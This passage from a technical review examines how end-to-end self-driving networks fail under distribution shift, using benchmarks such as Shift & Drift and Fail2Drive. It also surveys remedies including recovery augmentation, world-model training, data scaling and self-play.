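Mallak and Maalouf report that more training data raised mean success by 11.8 points, from 45.4% with five recorded drives to 57.2% with 14. But the five drives were from spring and the 14 from summer. A network trained on five summer drives scored 52.4%, so the gain within the same season was 4.8 points, and the other seven came from the change of season. A network trained on a single autumn drive scored 51.5%, more than the one trained on five spring drives. Part of the 4.8 points could be chance, given how much Codevilla and colleagues' networks varied between training runs.

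More varied data helped more clearly. When the BLIP-2 network also trained on rural summer nights, its success on urban streets by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, although the new data included no urban streets. Adding urban summer days as well raised success in urban rain from 80.7% to 93.1%, and on dry urban streets with animals from 63.6% to 87.5%. But success fell by one percentage point in the original training conditions and by five in snow. The large urban gains mostly show the benefit of filling a known gap, since the training data then included urban streets.

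### New cities without cameras

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested planners that receive no images, to study a new city's roads and traffic separately from its appearance. Like privileged planners, these planners get a map and the positions, sizes and speeds of surrounding road users, so a failure must come from planning.

The learned planners were trained on nuPlan, a collection of recordings from North America and Singapore. Canevaro and colleagues converted drone recordings from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco into 1,182 test scenes, in each of which the planner drives for 15 seconds. Because the drones filmed from above, no road user is hidden behind another, so the simulation remains complete when a planner leaves the recorded path. The table gives scores out of 100 for simulations in which other traffic moved as it did in the recordings.

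| Planner | Method | Familiar cities | New cities | Progress in new cities, relative to the human | Familiar cities, strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50% | 70.5 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36% | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39% | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49% | 52.9 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83% | 87.1 |

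Every planner did much worse in the new cities, and Diffusion Planner scored only 21.5 in Munich. These scores were calculated with several limits relaxed, because even the recorded human drivers scored about 65 under the usual rules. A car could leave the drivable area by 3 metres instead of 0.3 without a violation, and the required time to collision fell from 1 second to 0.5. With these changes, the human drivers scored 90.7.

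The new scenes contain many more pedestrians and cyclists, which makes them harder for any planner, so unfamiliarity does not explain the whole drop. Even PDM-Closed, which had not learned from recordings, lost nearly half its score, though its engineers may have tuned its rules to suit nuPlan. Canevaro and colleagues do not separate the effects of street layout, crowding and local driving habits, and leave that to future work.

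CaRL did better mostly because it kept moving. It avoided at-fault collisions in 89% of scenes, the same share as PDM-Closed and PLUTO. When other cars could react, its share was 84%, compared with 90% for PDM-Closed. CaRL had also trained on a reward for progress, safety and comfort, which closely matches the test's score. PLUTO gained the most from reactive traffic. Its score rose from 36.7 to 63.0, probably because recorded cars can't make room for a car that drives differently from the one in the recording. The ranking of planners therefore depends partly on how the simulator moves other traffic.

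The drift test kept the familiar cities but disturbed the car's motion. At each step the simulator added an error $x$ to the planner's steering rate, and another to its acceleration, which evolved as

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\theta x_k\,\Delta t+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon_k .$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, $\varepsilon_k$ is a new random number at each step, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\theta=2$ per second sets how quickly the error returns towards zero. An error lasts for about half a second, somewhat like a gust of wind. The team also tried noise that was independent at every step, with the same values of $\sigma$. That noise was typically about twice as large but did less damage, because independent errors largely cancel out while a lasting error moves the car somewhere new. At the strongest setting, Diffusion Planner scored 63.4 with independent noise and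 52.9 with drift.

In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the lane centre over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed in the middle. This is the compounding error that theory predicts for imitation learning, and it occurred even though the imitation planners had been trained to recover from disturbed positions. But PDM-Closed, which does not learn by imitation, lost 22 points, so imitation is not the only possible cause.

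In Canevaro and colleagues' tests, strong drift lowered Diffusion Planner's score by 37 points in familiar cities and 7 in new ones, and all the other planners also lost less in the new cities. These results suggest the opposite of the paper's claim that the two kinds of shift compound each other. The drops were probably smaller in new cities because many scenes there already scored close to zero.

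### From small networks to production models

Simulated results are more convincing when a real car confirms them. Amini and colleagues trained some networks only on recordings and others on VISTA's views from off-centre positions. The networks trained on VISTA's views drove better both in the simulator and on a test track. When the car started up to two metres off centre or turned by 30 degrees, camera networks trained on VISTA's views recovered 90% of the time, compared with 27% for those trained only on recordings. Mallak and colleagues drove a car with their network on a park road and in an underground garage. They report that it drove correctly, but give no count of interventions. *Sim2Val* (2025) compared an end-to-end system's driving on real roads with simulations of the same events, such as bends and stops, and found that measures like distance from the lane centre agreed closely.

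Such comparisons are rare. *DriveE2E* (2025) points out that traffic at a real junction never repeats, so two networks cannot be tested in identical traffic, and that moving a network from a simulator into a car means matching different sensors and controls. The existing comparisons mostly cover ordinary lane keeping, where a simulator is least likely to be wrong.

The percentages should not be applied to production cars. Mallak and Maalouf's networks did so much worse at night because most of them had never trained on night scenes, whereas Tesla's cars record every night of the year. A production network trained on data from a huge fleet will have different gaps, and its developer may have filled the ones that these studies found. Small networks are better evidence for how a failure can arise. The inertia problem, for instance, requires only imitation, a speed input and many recordings of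 waiting cars, and large networks can have all three. Whether a production model has the problem depends on what else its developers did, such as adding reinforcement learning.

Testing a production model one factor at a time would require matched scenes, like those in *Fail2Drive* (2026), which pairs each altered CARLA route with an unaltered one at the same location. It would also require a list of the model's training scenes, which developers do not publish.

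## Simulated driving among unfamiliar obstacles and situations

A network can cope with new weather and still drive into hay bales across a familiar road. *Fail2Drive*, which Simon Gerstenecker, Andreas Geiger and Katrin Renz of the University of Tübingen released in April 2026, tests for this kind of failure in the CARLA simulator. Its scenes contain things missing from CARLA's standard scenarios, such as crossing animals, badly parked cars and a wall printed with a picture of a road.

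### How earlier tests could reward memory

Most CARLA benchmarks test networks on the same kinds of event they trained on. Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark, has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of event, such as an accident or a construction site in the lane. The events in training and testing are built from the same small stock of 3D models. A CARLA construction site, for example, has a standard warning sign with traffic cones behind it. A network that learns to change lanes whenever it sees cones, without checking whether they are in its way, will therefore score as well as one that works out where there is room to drive.

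The Tübingen team created 17 new types of scenario and added 30 new objects to the simulator, including 17 animals. They set up 100 pairs of short routes, 219 metres long on average. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road, traffic and destination, but one contains a standard CARLA scene and the other an altered version of it. For example, a pedestrian might cross the road in the standard scene and a crocodile in the altered one. If a network passes the standard route but fails the altered one, the failure cannot be due to the place or the traffic. Developers may pretrain their networks on any outside data, but must not train on the benchmark's own scenarios or objects.

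Some alterations are much bigger than others. One pair consists of a road blocked by lorries and the same road with nothing on it. A lower score on the blocked road may be due to the obstacle being unfamiliar, or just to obstacles being harder to deal with than an empty road.

### What the scores count

The benchmark uses two scores. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, write the first one, the driving score, as

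$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{RC}_i\prod_j p_{i,j},$$

where $\mathrm{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and each $p_{i,j}$ is a penalty factor for one infraction. If a collision has a factor of 0.6, a car that hits something but reaches the end gets 60 for that route. The other score, the success rate (SR), is the share of routes that the car finishes in time with no infraction, so the same car gets nothing for that route.

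The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, $2\,\mathrm{DS}\cdot\mathrm{SR}/(\mathrm{DS}+\mathrm{SR})$. It is closer to the lower one and is zero if the car succeeds on no route. The benchmark's reported changes are relative, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a 25% drop.

### Results for seven learned planners

The team tested UniAD and five other networks that use sensor data. TCP is a small network with one camera, and HiP-AD uses six cameras. SimLingo and Orion are built on language models, and TransFuser++ is a later version of TransFuser. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) had already described the seventh planner, which learned by imitation but receives true object positions from the simulator. The last row of the table shows a privileged planner with hand-written rules.

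| Planner | Input | Success, unaltered routes | Success, altered routes | Change in success | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | −17.6% |
| Orion | Cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | Camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | −23.1% |
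| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | −25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D | True positions, rules | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | −1.7% |

The seven learned planners lost 22.8% of their success rate on average. The four strongest completed 71% to 85% of the unaltered routes but only 55% to 61% of the altered ones, so their success rates differed much less on the altered routes. Orion's drop was small, but this doesn't show robustness because Orion had failed on nearly half of the unaltered routes.

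All the routes are in CARLA's Town13 map, and at least one of the planners was trained partly on that map. Nearly 40% of PlanT 2.0's training data came from there. When the team left those data out, PlanT 2.0's score on CARLA's long validation routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4. Its successes in these tests therefore fell by almost a third despite the advantage of a familiar town.

### Braking transferred better than steering

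The team sorted the new scenarios into four categories and compared the four strongest learned planners on each. The combined scores below are averages of the four planners' published results.

| What the altered scene requires | Example | Combined score, altered routes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | Waiting at a fully blocked road | 39 | −53.6% |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | Passing a car parked at an odd angle | 41 | −33.6% |
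| Braking for an unfamiliar object | Stopping for a deer | 76 | −7.2% |
| Ignoring an irrelevant object | Passing a construction site beside the road | 86 | −4.4% |

On the altered routes, the planners did about equally badly in the first two categories, steering and new behaviour. Scores dropped more for new behaviour mainly because the unaltered routes in that category were easier, with a combined score of about 86 compared with 62 for steering. Many of them were empty roads, whereas the unaltered steering routes already had a standard obstacle to get around.

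Braking probably transfers well because CARLA's training scenes contain many reasons to brake, including cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs. They contain far fewer reasons to leave the lane. In the hardest steering scenario, arbitrary objects blocked the car's path, and the four planners' combined scores were between 11 and 23. Many of these objects came from the same source as CARLA's own, so a different visual style is unlikely to explain the failures.

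Unfamiliar objects do not always cause trouble, however. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed 14 objects one at a time at the roadside, each extending half a metre into the road and leaving about eight metres free. All six systems tested passed 12 of the objects, including a dog house and a trampoline, without contact in every run. Only a vending machine and a plastic chair made some of the cars stop or hesitate. The cars hardly had to detour in this test, so the type of object may matter mainly when a car has to leave its lane.

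### The printed wall and other blocked roads

In the most extreme scenario, a large wall blocks the road. In four of five cases, the wall shows a full-size picture of a road. The car should stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove the wall. All four planners fell from a combined score of about 100 on the empty road to zero. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it.

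The printed picture cannot fully explain the failures. PlanT 2.0 failed even though it receives no images, and TransFuser++ did not react even though a printed picture does not affect its lidar. None of the planners succeeded at the plain brick wall either.

In a related scenario, lorries, vans and hay bales block the road. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed. The obstacles in the training data always left a way past, so none of the training drives showed a car waiting for a blocked road to clear.

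What blocks the road may also affect whether a network stops. Bulat and colleagues narrowed the gap between two parked cars until it closed. In the 12 runs where the gap was too narrow to drive through, TransFuser++ always stopped and SimLingo always drove into the cars. SimLingo still got the higher driving score, 52.2 against 40.6, because it made more progress along the route. *Fail2Drive* partly avoids this problem by removing the blockage after a minute, so a car that waited can finish, and by also reporting the success rate.

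### Missing signs, walking pedestrians and animals

Other scenarios remove or replace parts of a standard construction site. Removing the main warning sign lowered the combined score of TransFuser++ from 33 to zero and that of SimLingo from 76 to 56, although other parts of the site still blocked the lane. PlanT 2.0 reacted to the cones instead, and its score fell from 100 to zero when only the large sign was left in the lane.

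This is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that happens to work throughout the training data. Here the sign, the cones and the blocked lane always appeared together. The exact scores are less certain than the pattern because the 100 pairs cover 17 types of scenario, with about six pairs each on average, and the construction type is divided further into variants. *Safe2Drive* (2026) has since added 75 work-zone routes based on a state transport authority's guidelines, which would allow a more thorough test.

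In another scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane in front of the car. The car should follow at a distance or overtake safely. Planners often came too close and hit the pedestrians when they paused. SimLingo did worst. It collided in 87% of cases, and its combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7.

SimLingo also generates text describing its driving. In these scenes, the text often described following a car or a cyclist that did not exist. Cars in CARLA normally follow other vehicles, so the training text probably had no phrase for following people on foot. On Bench2Drive, Ling and colleagues found that generating such text improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest.

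Animals caused fewer failures. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to detect animals with long, visible legs, such as deer and zebras, and HiP-AD sometimes labelled the legs as a pedestrian. Both networks often missed or misclassified low, compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles. Their detection evidently generalised beyond the appearance of CARLA's pedestrians, but it still depended on an upright shape.

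SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 also had noticeably more collisions when an ordinary car took the right of way from the test car. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles do this.

### Shortcuts in a planner that receives true positions

PlanT 2.0 has no cameras, so its faults are easier to trace than those of a sensor-based network. Its main input is a list of boxes, each with a type, position, size and speed, and it also receives a coarse drawing of the nearby roads. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved, added or removed boxes and recorded how the planned path and speed changed.

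When a construction site was moved into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were in front of it. It also swerved for a site beside the road. In the later driving tests, it made a full evasive manoeuvre around a mailbox on the centre line, which was in a similar position to the cones at a construction site.

The planner had also memorised the shape of its lane changes. At moderate distances from an obstacle, it planned a correct lane change. When the team moved the car closer, the planner produced a lane change of about the same steepness, which led into the obstacle. The training drives came from PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that always changes lanes in nearly the same way, so they contained few examples of other lane changes.

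Another fault resembles the brake-light case of causal confusion. PDM-Lite pulls out to overtake only when the oncoming lane is clear, and the training data contain only successful drives. In the data, therefore, whenever the car was at an angle to its lane, the road was clear. The team took four scenes with oncoming traffic and changed only the car's angle. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped from waiting to normal driving. A car that had begun to pull out would thus continue even if another vehicle appeared.

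In a third type of scene, a parked car pulls out in front of the planner's car. PlanT 2.0 had learned to brake before the parked car moved, because the way CARLA arranges the vehicles makes the event predictable. But CARLA times the event by the speed of the planner's car, so braking early delays it. The planner could then end up less than six metres from a parked car that had still not moved. This situation was missing from its training data, and it planned to drive on at 36 km/h.

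The network often accelerated again after a collision, because no training drive included one. The team suggests training drives with larger safety margins and more varied obstacles and lane changes, but did not test whether these would work.

### What true positions reveal about perception and planning

PlanT 2.0 is a planner that receives the true positions of objects, yet its combined score fell by 25.0% on the altered routes, more than that of any sensor-based network. It ended at 64.8, slightly below the 67.5 of TransFuser++. If networks failed mainly because they could not recognise unfamiliar objects, PlanT 2.0 should have done much better. Better detection alone would therefore not make a planner like this one robust.

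PlanT 2.0, however, receives the true positions of only some objects. It never receives fences, which it repeatedly hit when oncoming traffic forced it to the side. The only stationary objects in its training data other than vehicles came from construction sites, so the box for an unfamiliar obstacle can be out-of-distribution. Perception also clearly fails in some of the sensor-based networks. For example, TransFuser++ drew no box around certain large obstacles that were plainly visible in its lidar data.

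The rule-based planner, PDMLite-F2D, lost only 1.7%, but the Tübingen team had extended PDM-Lite specifically to handle the new scenarios, so that they could check that each one was solvable. PlanT 2.0 uses the same kind of privileged information, but it learned from drives by the older version of PDM-Lite, and the benchmark's rules forbid training it on the new scenes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hand-written rules cope with unfamiliar scenes better than learned planning does. PDMLite-F2D's 95.3% success rate is good evidence that the altered routes can be driven safely, but almost no evidence of how the planner would handle scenes its rules weren't written for.

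Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine 49 to 68 centimetres into the lane, always leaving enough room to pass. The rule-based planner, which avoids obstacles by following a scripted shift around objects registered with it, hit the machine in all 36 runs. HiP-AD, which has to find the machine with its cameras, passed without contact in 20 of 36 runs, but three other learned networks hit it every time.

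A fairer test of rules is to finish writing them before seeing the new scenes. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *ROSE-Drive*. They combined existing networks with programmed driving skills, such as planning a path around whatever blocks the lane, and used a language model to help choose between them. They developed the system on other CARLA routes and then ran it unchanged on the Tübingen benchmark. The system raised SimLingo's success rate, averaged over altered and unaltered routes, from 67.2% to 80.0%. After they revised the skills using the benchmark itself, the rate reached 92.0%.

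About half of the improvement came before the developers had used the new scenes, and some of that half may be due to the lidar that the system added to SimLingo's single camera. Rules about geometry, such as the obstacle's width and where the road is free, seem to work for new objects too. But the last figure, like the rule-based planner's, partly measures how well people can prepare for a test they have seen.

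### Newer networks and added checks

Networks have improved since the first results. *AutoAgent0* (2026) lists these success rates:

| Network | Unaltered routes | Altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −18% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | −17% |

BridgeDrive now does nearly as well on the altered routes as SimLingo did on the unaltered ones. But the four networks still succeed 20% less often on average on altered routes than on unaltered ones, a drop not much smaller than that of the original seven. Most of the progress has therefore been in general driving ability, and only a little in handling unfamiliar scenes.

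*AutoAgent0* mainly adds a system that checks the paths an existing network plans. Rules test each path against a separately detected scene. If every path fails, a large vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or going around, and the rules test that too. On 80 altered routes that the developers had not used for calibration, the system raised the success rate of the SparseDriveV2 network from 52.5% to 85.0%.

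Across all routes, altered and unaltered, the rules alone cut collisions from 0.45 to 0.10 per route, but the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car often had no alternative when the rules excluded a path. Adding better detection and the recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate to 83.4%. Giving the system the true positions of objects raised it further, to 90.3%, so perception was the main remaining weakness once the system could plan better. The vision-language model takes seconds to decide, which is too slow for an emergency at speed.

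Further training can also teach some of the missing behaviour. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, let a version of SimLingo drive in CARLA and trained it on corrections for situations where it crashed or nearly crashed. Its success rate on the altered routes was 63%, compared with 55% for the original. It learned to stop at fully blocked roads, although its training routes had none.

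### From CARLA to real roads

The Tübingen team argues that robustness in CARLA is a necessary first step toward robustness on real roads, but is not enough on its own. CARLA's images are only partly realistic, and 17 scenario types cannot cover every rare event. Calling robustness in CARLA necessary is reasonable for a network trained there, but a network trained on real video might fail in CARLA only because the images look artificial.

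The PlanT 2.0 paper also warns that some of the faults may come from CARLA's scripted events or from the way PDM-Lite drives. Recordings of real drivers contain thousands of different construction sites and lane changes, so a production network is unlikely to depend on one type of traffic cone. It could still learn a subtler shortcut of the same kind, since cones, signs and blocked lanes usually appear together on real roads too.

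Some evidence suggests that driving models also fail to act on obstacles outside CARLA. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a language-reasoning driving model in 24 scenes reconstructed from recorded drives, with and without a stopped vehicle ahead. The model could replan as it approached. Adding the vehicle raised the rate of front collisions from about one run in four to about four in five. The size of the increase is uncertain because there were so few scenes (the 95% interval runs from 33 to 75 percentage points). A stopped vehicle is a much less unusual obstacle than a printed wall.

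## Training experiments meant to make driving networks more robust

Many of the failures in simulation occurred because the training data had no examples of returning from the verge, waiting at a blocked road or driving at night. Researchers have tried to address this by creating examples of recovery, collecting more recordings, redesigning the planner, training the network through practice instead of imitation, and letting it keep learning in the car. Each remedy helps with some kinds of distribution shift but does little about the others.

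### Recovery from the car's own errors

Recordings of good drivers lack examples of recovery, so the oldest remedy for compounding error is to create those examples artificially. Pomerleau trained ALVINN in 1989 on computer-generated road images, which could show the road from any position. For a later version, he shifted and rotated real camera images and paired each with the steering that would bring the car back on course. PilotNet's developers did much the same in 2016 with two extra cameras, one on each side of the central one. An image from the left camera looks roughly like what the central camera would record if the car had drifted left, so they paired it with a command to steer back to the right.

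ChauffeurNet, which Mayank Bansal and colleagues at Waymo described in 2018, applied the idea to whole trajectories. Its input was a drawn, top-down picture of the road and traffic, so the team did not have to warp photographs. They moved the car off its recorded path, fitted a smooth route back, and trained the network on the result. Further loss terms penalised predicted positions that overlapped another road user or lay off the road.

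Warping images is harder with six cameras, because all the views have to stay consistent. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) move the bird's-eye grid instead of warping the images. For each training example, they turn the grid by up to 22.5 degrees and shift it sideways by up to 75 centimetres, then move the labelled objects and the recorded path to match. The network can then no longer rely on the right path running straight up the grid, and has to use the images to work out where the road is.

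In CARLA, a planner trained with the shifted grids completed 57.4% of the Bench2Drive routes. Trained without the shifted grids, it completed 33.6% and left its lane or hit fixed objects 5.7 times as often. The average path error on recorded data was almost the same in both cases, 1.43 and 1.47 metres, so an open-loop test would have shown almost none of the benefit.

Rotation can also make up for a shortage of turns in the recordings. Only 18% of the human paths in NAVSIM turn by more than 30 degrees. *DriveSuprim*, by Yao, Li and colleagues, joins neighbouring camera views into a panorama and crops it off-centre, as if the car were pointing another way. Relative to the rotated car, a straight recorded path bears left or right, so the network gets more practice at choosing such paths.

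All these methods add training examples from positions that a car can reach through its own small errors. They add no new streets, weather or obstacles, since a shifted photograph still shows the same road. The engineers also have to guess which errors the network will make.

### Training inside a learned simulator

DAgger lets the network drive, so no one has to guess which states it will reach, but an expert must supply the right action in each one. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the road and the expert with a trained model. The researchers work at comma.ai, which develops openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that runs in many ordinary cars.

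Their world model is a learned video simulator, like the one Tesla uses for testing. The main version has 500 million parameters and learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings. For each simulated stretch, it receives two seconds of real video from before the stretch and one second from after it. The later second fixes where the drive has to end. The model can therefore also output a path from the car's current position, however poor, to where the human driver ended up. Training then repeats four steps:

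1. The driving network chooses an action from the last two seconds of images.
2. A vehicle model calculates where the car goes, with variations such as wind and delayed steering.
3. The world model generates the image from the new position and a path back to the human's route.
4. The training procedure adjusts the driving network towards the action that this path requires.

The team also tried an older kind of simulator that, like VISTA, redraws recorded images from a new position. It works only within about four metres of the recorded path, other cars don't react, and headlights and reflections look wrong at night. Its visual flaws also grow with the car's distance from the recorded path, so the driving network could learn to infer the right correction from the flaws instead of the road. To discourage this, the team added noise that limits the information in the image features to about 700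 bits.

They then tested three versions of the driving network in MetaDrive, a separate simulator with computer graphics:

| Training method | Settled in the lane | Completed a lane change | Path error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Redrawn images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The network with the lowest error on recordings drove by far the worst. The cars in these tests started with small offsets, and this network, trained by plain imitation, had few examples of correcting them in its training.

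comma.ai released both simulator-trained versions to a group of 500 users for about two months. The version trained on redrawn images steered for 48.1% of the distance, and the world-model version for 52.5%. This shows that people found both useful enough to leave on. It is weak evidence about safety, because drivers choose where to switch the system on and the figures don't count mistakes. The networks also controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise control with radar set the speed.

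The world model has no visible four-metre limit, but it isn't fully faithful either. When the team set the car to move half a metre sideways, the model generated a smaller movement. Like other learned simulators, it is least dependable for scenes missing from its recordings, so the method mainly makes a network better at recovering on familiar kinds of road.

### What more recordings buy

Training on more recordings could in principle help with every kind of shift, because fewer scenes would be unfamiliar. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues measured the gain at NVIDIA by training one design on different amounts of driving, from 16 to 8,192 hours, recorded in more than ten countries. The network had about 18 million parameters and used an image from the front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction such as "turn"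 to output a path for the next three seconds. The test recordings came from different regions than the training recordings, but had the same mix of road types, weather and light.

The team measured how far the end of the planned path was from the human's. Relative to the error with 16 hours of data, their fitted curve is

$$E(x)=0.543+1.358\,x^{-0.396},$$

where $x$ is the number of hours. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.58, so 512 times as much data cut the error by about 42%. The term 0.543 is a floor that no amount of data removes, and it lies only 7% below the error already reached. By the team's estimate, the next 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000.

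That floor is specific to this network. A version with 31.5 million parameters needed about 3,000 hours to match the smaller network's best result. The estimates also tend to be optimistic. Using results up to 2,048 hours, the team's formula predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error level that actually took 8,192 hours.

Recording ordinary driving is a slow way to collect unusual situations. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%, so a thousand extra hours would add only about 30 hours of lane changes. According to the fitted curves, the error fell by about 42% for lane keeping and 41% for turns, but only 30% for lane changes. Rare events accumulate far more slowly. Waymo's search for unusual situations kept 0.03% of the distance driven, which would be roughly 20 minutes in a thousand hours.

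In closed-loop tests, the gains from more training data stopped early. Naumann and colleagues tested their networks in NVIDIA's own simulator on two stretches of motorway with little traffic, and measured how far each drove before leaving the road. The distance grew with up to 256 hours of training data, then levelled off at around one kilometre, or 36 seconds at 100 km/h. Larger planning heads and altered training images made no difference. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) had already found the same difference between the two kinds of test. Results improved steadily on recordings but not in simulated driving.

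Naumann and colleagues partly blame compounding error and suggest adding recovery drives to the training data. Differences between real and simulated images may also have contributed. The test was narrow, covering only two easy stretches of road.

A much larger experiment at Waymo had a more encouraging result. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. They trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters to predict the movements of the car and up to seven other road users. These models receive a map, traffic-light states and the positions of detected road users, so the study says nothing about unfamiliar images. The prediction loss followed

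$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty,$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation in training, $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is again a floor. The best model size grew as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of training examples as $C^{0.44}$. With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore use a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. At a given budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving needs relatively more data because uncommon manoeuvres are so thinly represented.

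The models then drove in simulation for 30 seconds at a time, among traffic that partly replayed recordings and partly reacted to the car. A drive failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures kept falling as training computation grew, along a curve of the same shape. The test scenes came from a search for interesting and varied situations, so the improvement was not confined to empty roads.

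Several differences could explain why Waymo's models kept improving and NVIDIA's did not. Waymo's models did not have to process simulated images. They chose among discrete movements, which Baniodeh and colleagues think may limit compounding error. At each step, the car followed the most typical of 128 sampled plans, with a small bonus for progress. Waymo also increased model size and data together. Two of its three failure conditions measure how similar the car's progress is to a human driver's, which is close to the models' training objective.

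Which recordings are added to the training data seems to matter as much as how many. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. The 2024 scaling study also reports that networks with enough data could handle new combinations of familiar elements. That would help with a snow-covered roundabout if the network had seen snow and roundabouts separately, but less with an object it had never seen, such as a mattress on the road.

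### Planner designs that make use of the data

A network's internal structure also affects what it learns from a given set of recordings. Holtz and colleagues examined this in CARLA with a planner that uses six cameras and a bird's-eye grid of 100 by 100 cells. More detail in the grid helps a network locate objects. To test whether it also helps planning, they removed the grid's left and right edges and merged the remaining cells into blocks before passing them to the planner.

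| Grid passed to the planner | Number of blocks | Routes completed | Path error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| Edges removed | 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| Edges removed, cells merged 2×2 | 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| Edges removed, cells merged 4×4 | 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| Edges removed, cells merged 5×5 | 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

Their explanation is causal confusion. With 10,000 cells to draw on, the planner can link an action to a distant landmark that happened to be in view when the expert took it. Maps of the planner's attention support this, since they show strong responses to scattered, irrelevant places and hardly any to oncoming traffic. Hiding the edges of the grid during testing, without retraining, raised the success rate to 41.4%, which also supports the explanation. However, merging too many cells destroys detail that the planner needs.

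The remaining experiments changed the planner's output. A standard plan is a list of positions at fixed times, which combines the choice of route with the choice of speed. Separating the two reduced lane departures and collisions with fixed objects, from 0.185 to 0.055 per route with a regression head. A diffusion head reduced timing failures, such as hitting other road users or running red lights. The planner completed 59.4% of routes with both changes and 51.7% with neither.

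The diffusion head also improved more with extra data. Holtz and colleagues wrote a program that creates new combinations of routes and events, and varies the distances so that the network can't memorise them. As they repeatedly doubled the training set, the regression planner improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes, while the diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate up to the largest set. Their final network, BevAD, rose from 55.3% to 72.7% with 8,000 additional routes. It also learned to make way for an ambulance approaching from behind, which it could not do with the smaller set.

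This is the best evidence so far that closed-loop driving need not level off as data grow, although the data came from a simulator, where engineers can generate as many encounters with ambulances, for example, as training requires. The extra routes trained BevAD on more of the kinds of event that Bench2Drive tests. On the Tübingen benchmark's altered events, BevAD still lost about as much of its success rate as other recent networks did. It also still shows causal confusion. Red-light violations occurred in 19% of its failed runs, for instance when it drove off at a red light once pedestrians had crossed.

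The smaller grid had a modest effect on real images. In NAVSIM, BevAD scored 86.6, compared with 85.9 when it kept the edges of the grid and 85.6 when it kept the cells separate. Removing the edges also suits CARLA's maps, and Holtz and colleagues warn that the compression may not carry over to motorways, where a car must react to distant objects.

### Practice in place of imitation

Self-play trains a driving network without recordings of human driving. Copies of one network control all the cars in a simulated town, and each learns by trial and error to reach its destination without crashing. The copies drive badly early in training, so they get plenty of practice with near misses, blocked lanes and their own mistakes. In 2025, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a network this way over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. They reported that it averaged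 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

That record depends on how the other road users behave. *SHRED* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's pedestrians, cyclists and cars all move according to the same vehicle-like equations, and instead gives each type its own motion, rewards and goals. A network trained only with copies of itself may also develop habits that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It adds a reward for actions that are likely under a separate model trained on recordings of human driving.

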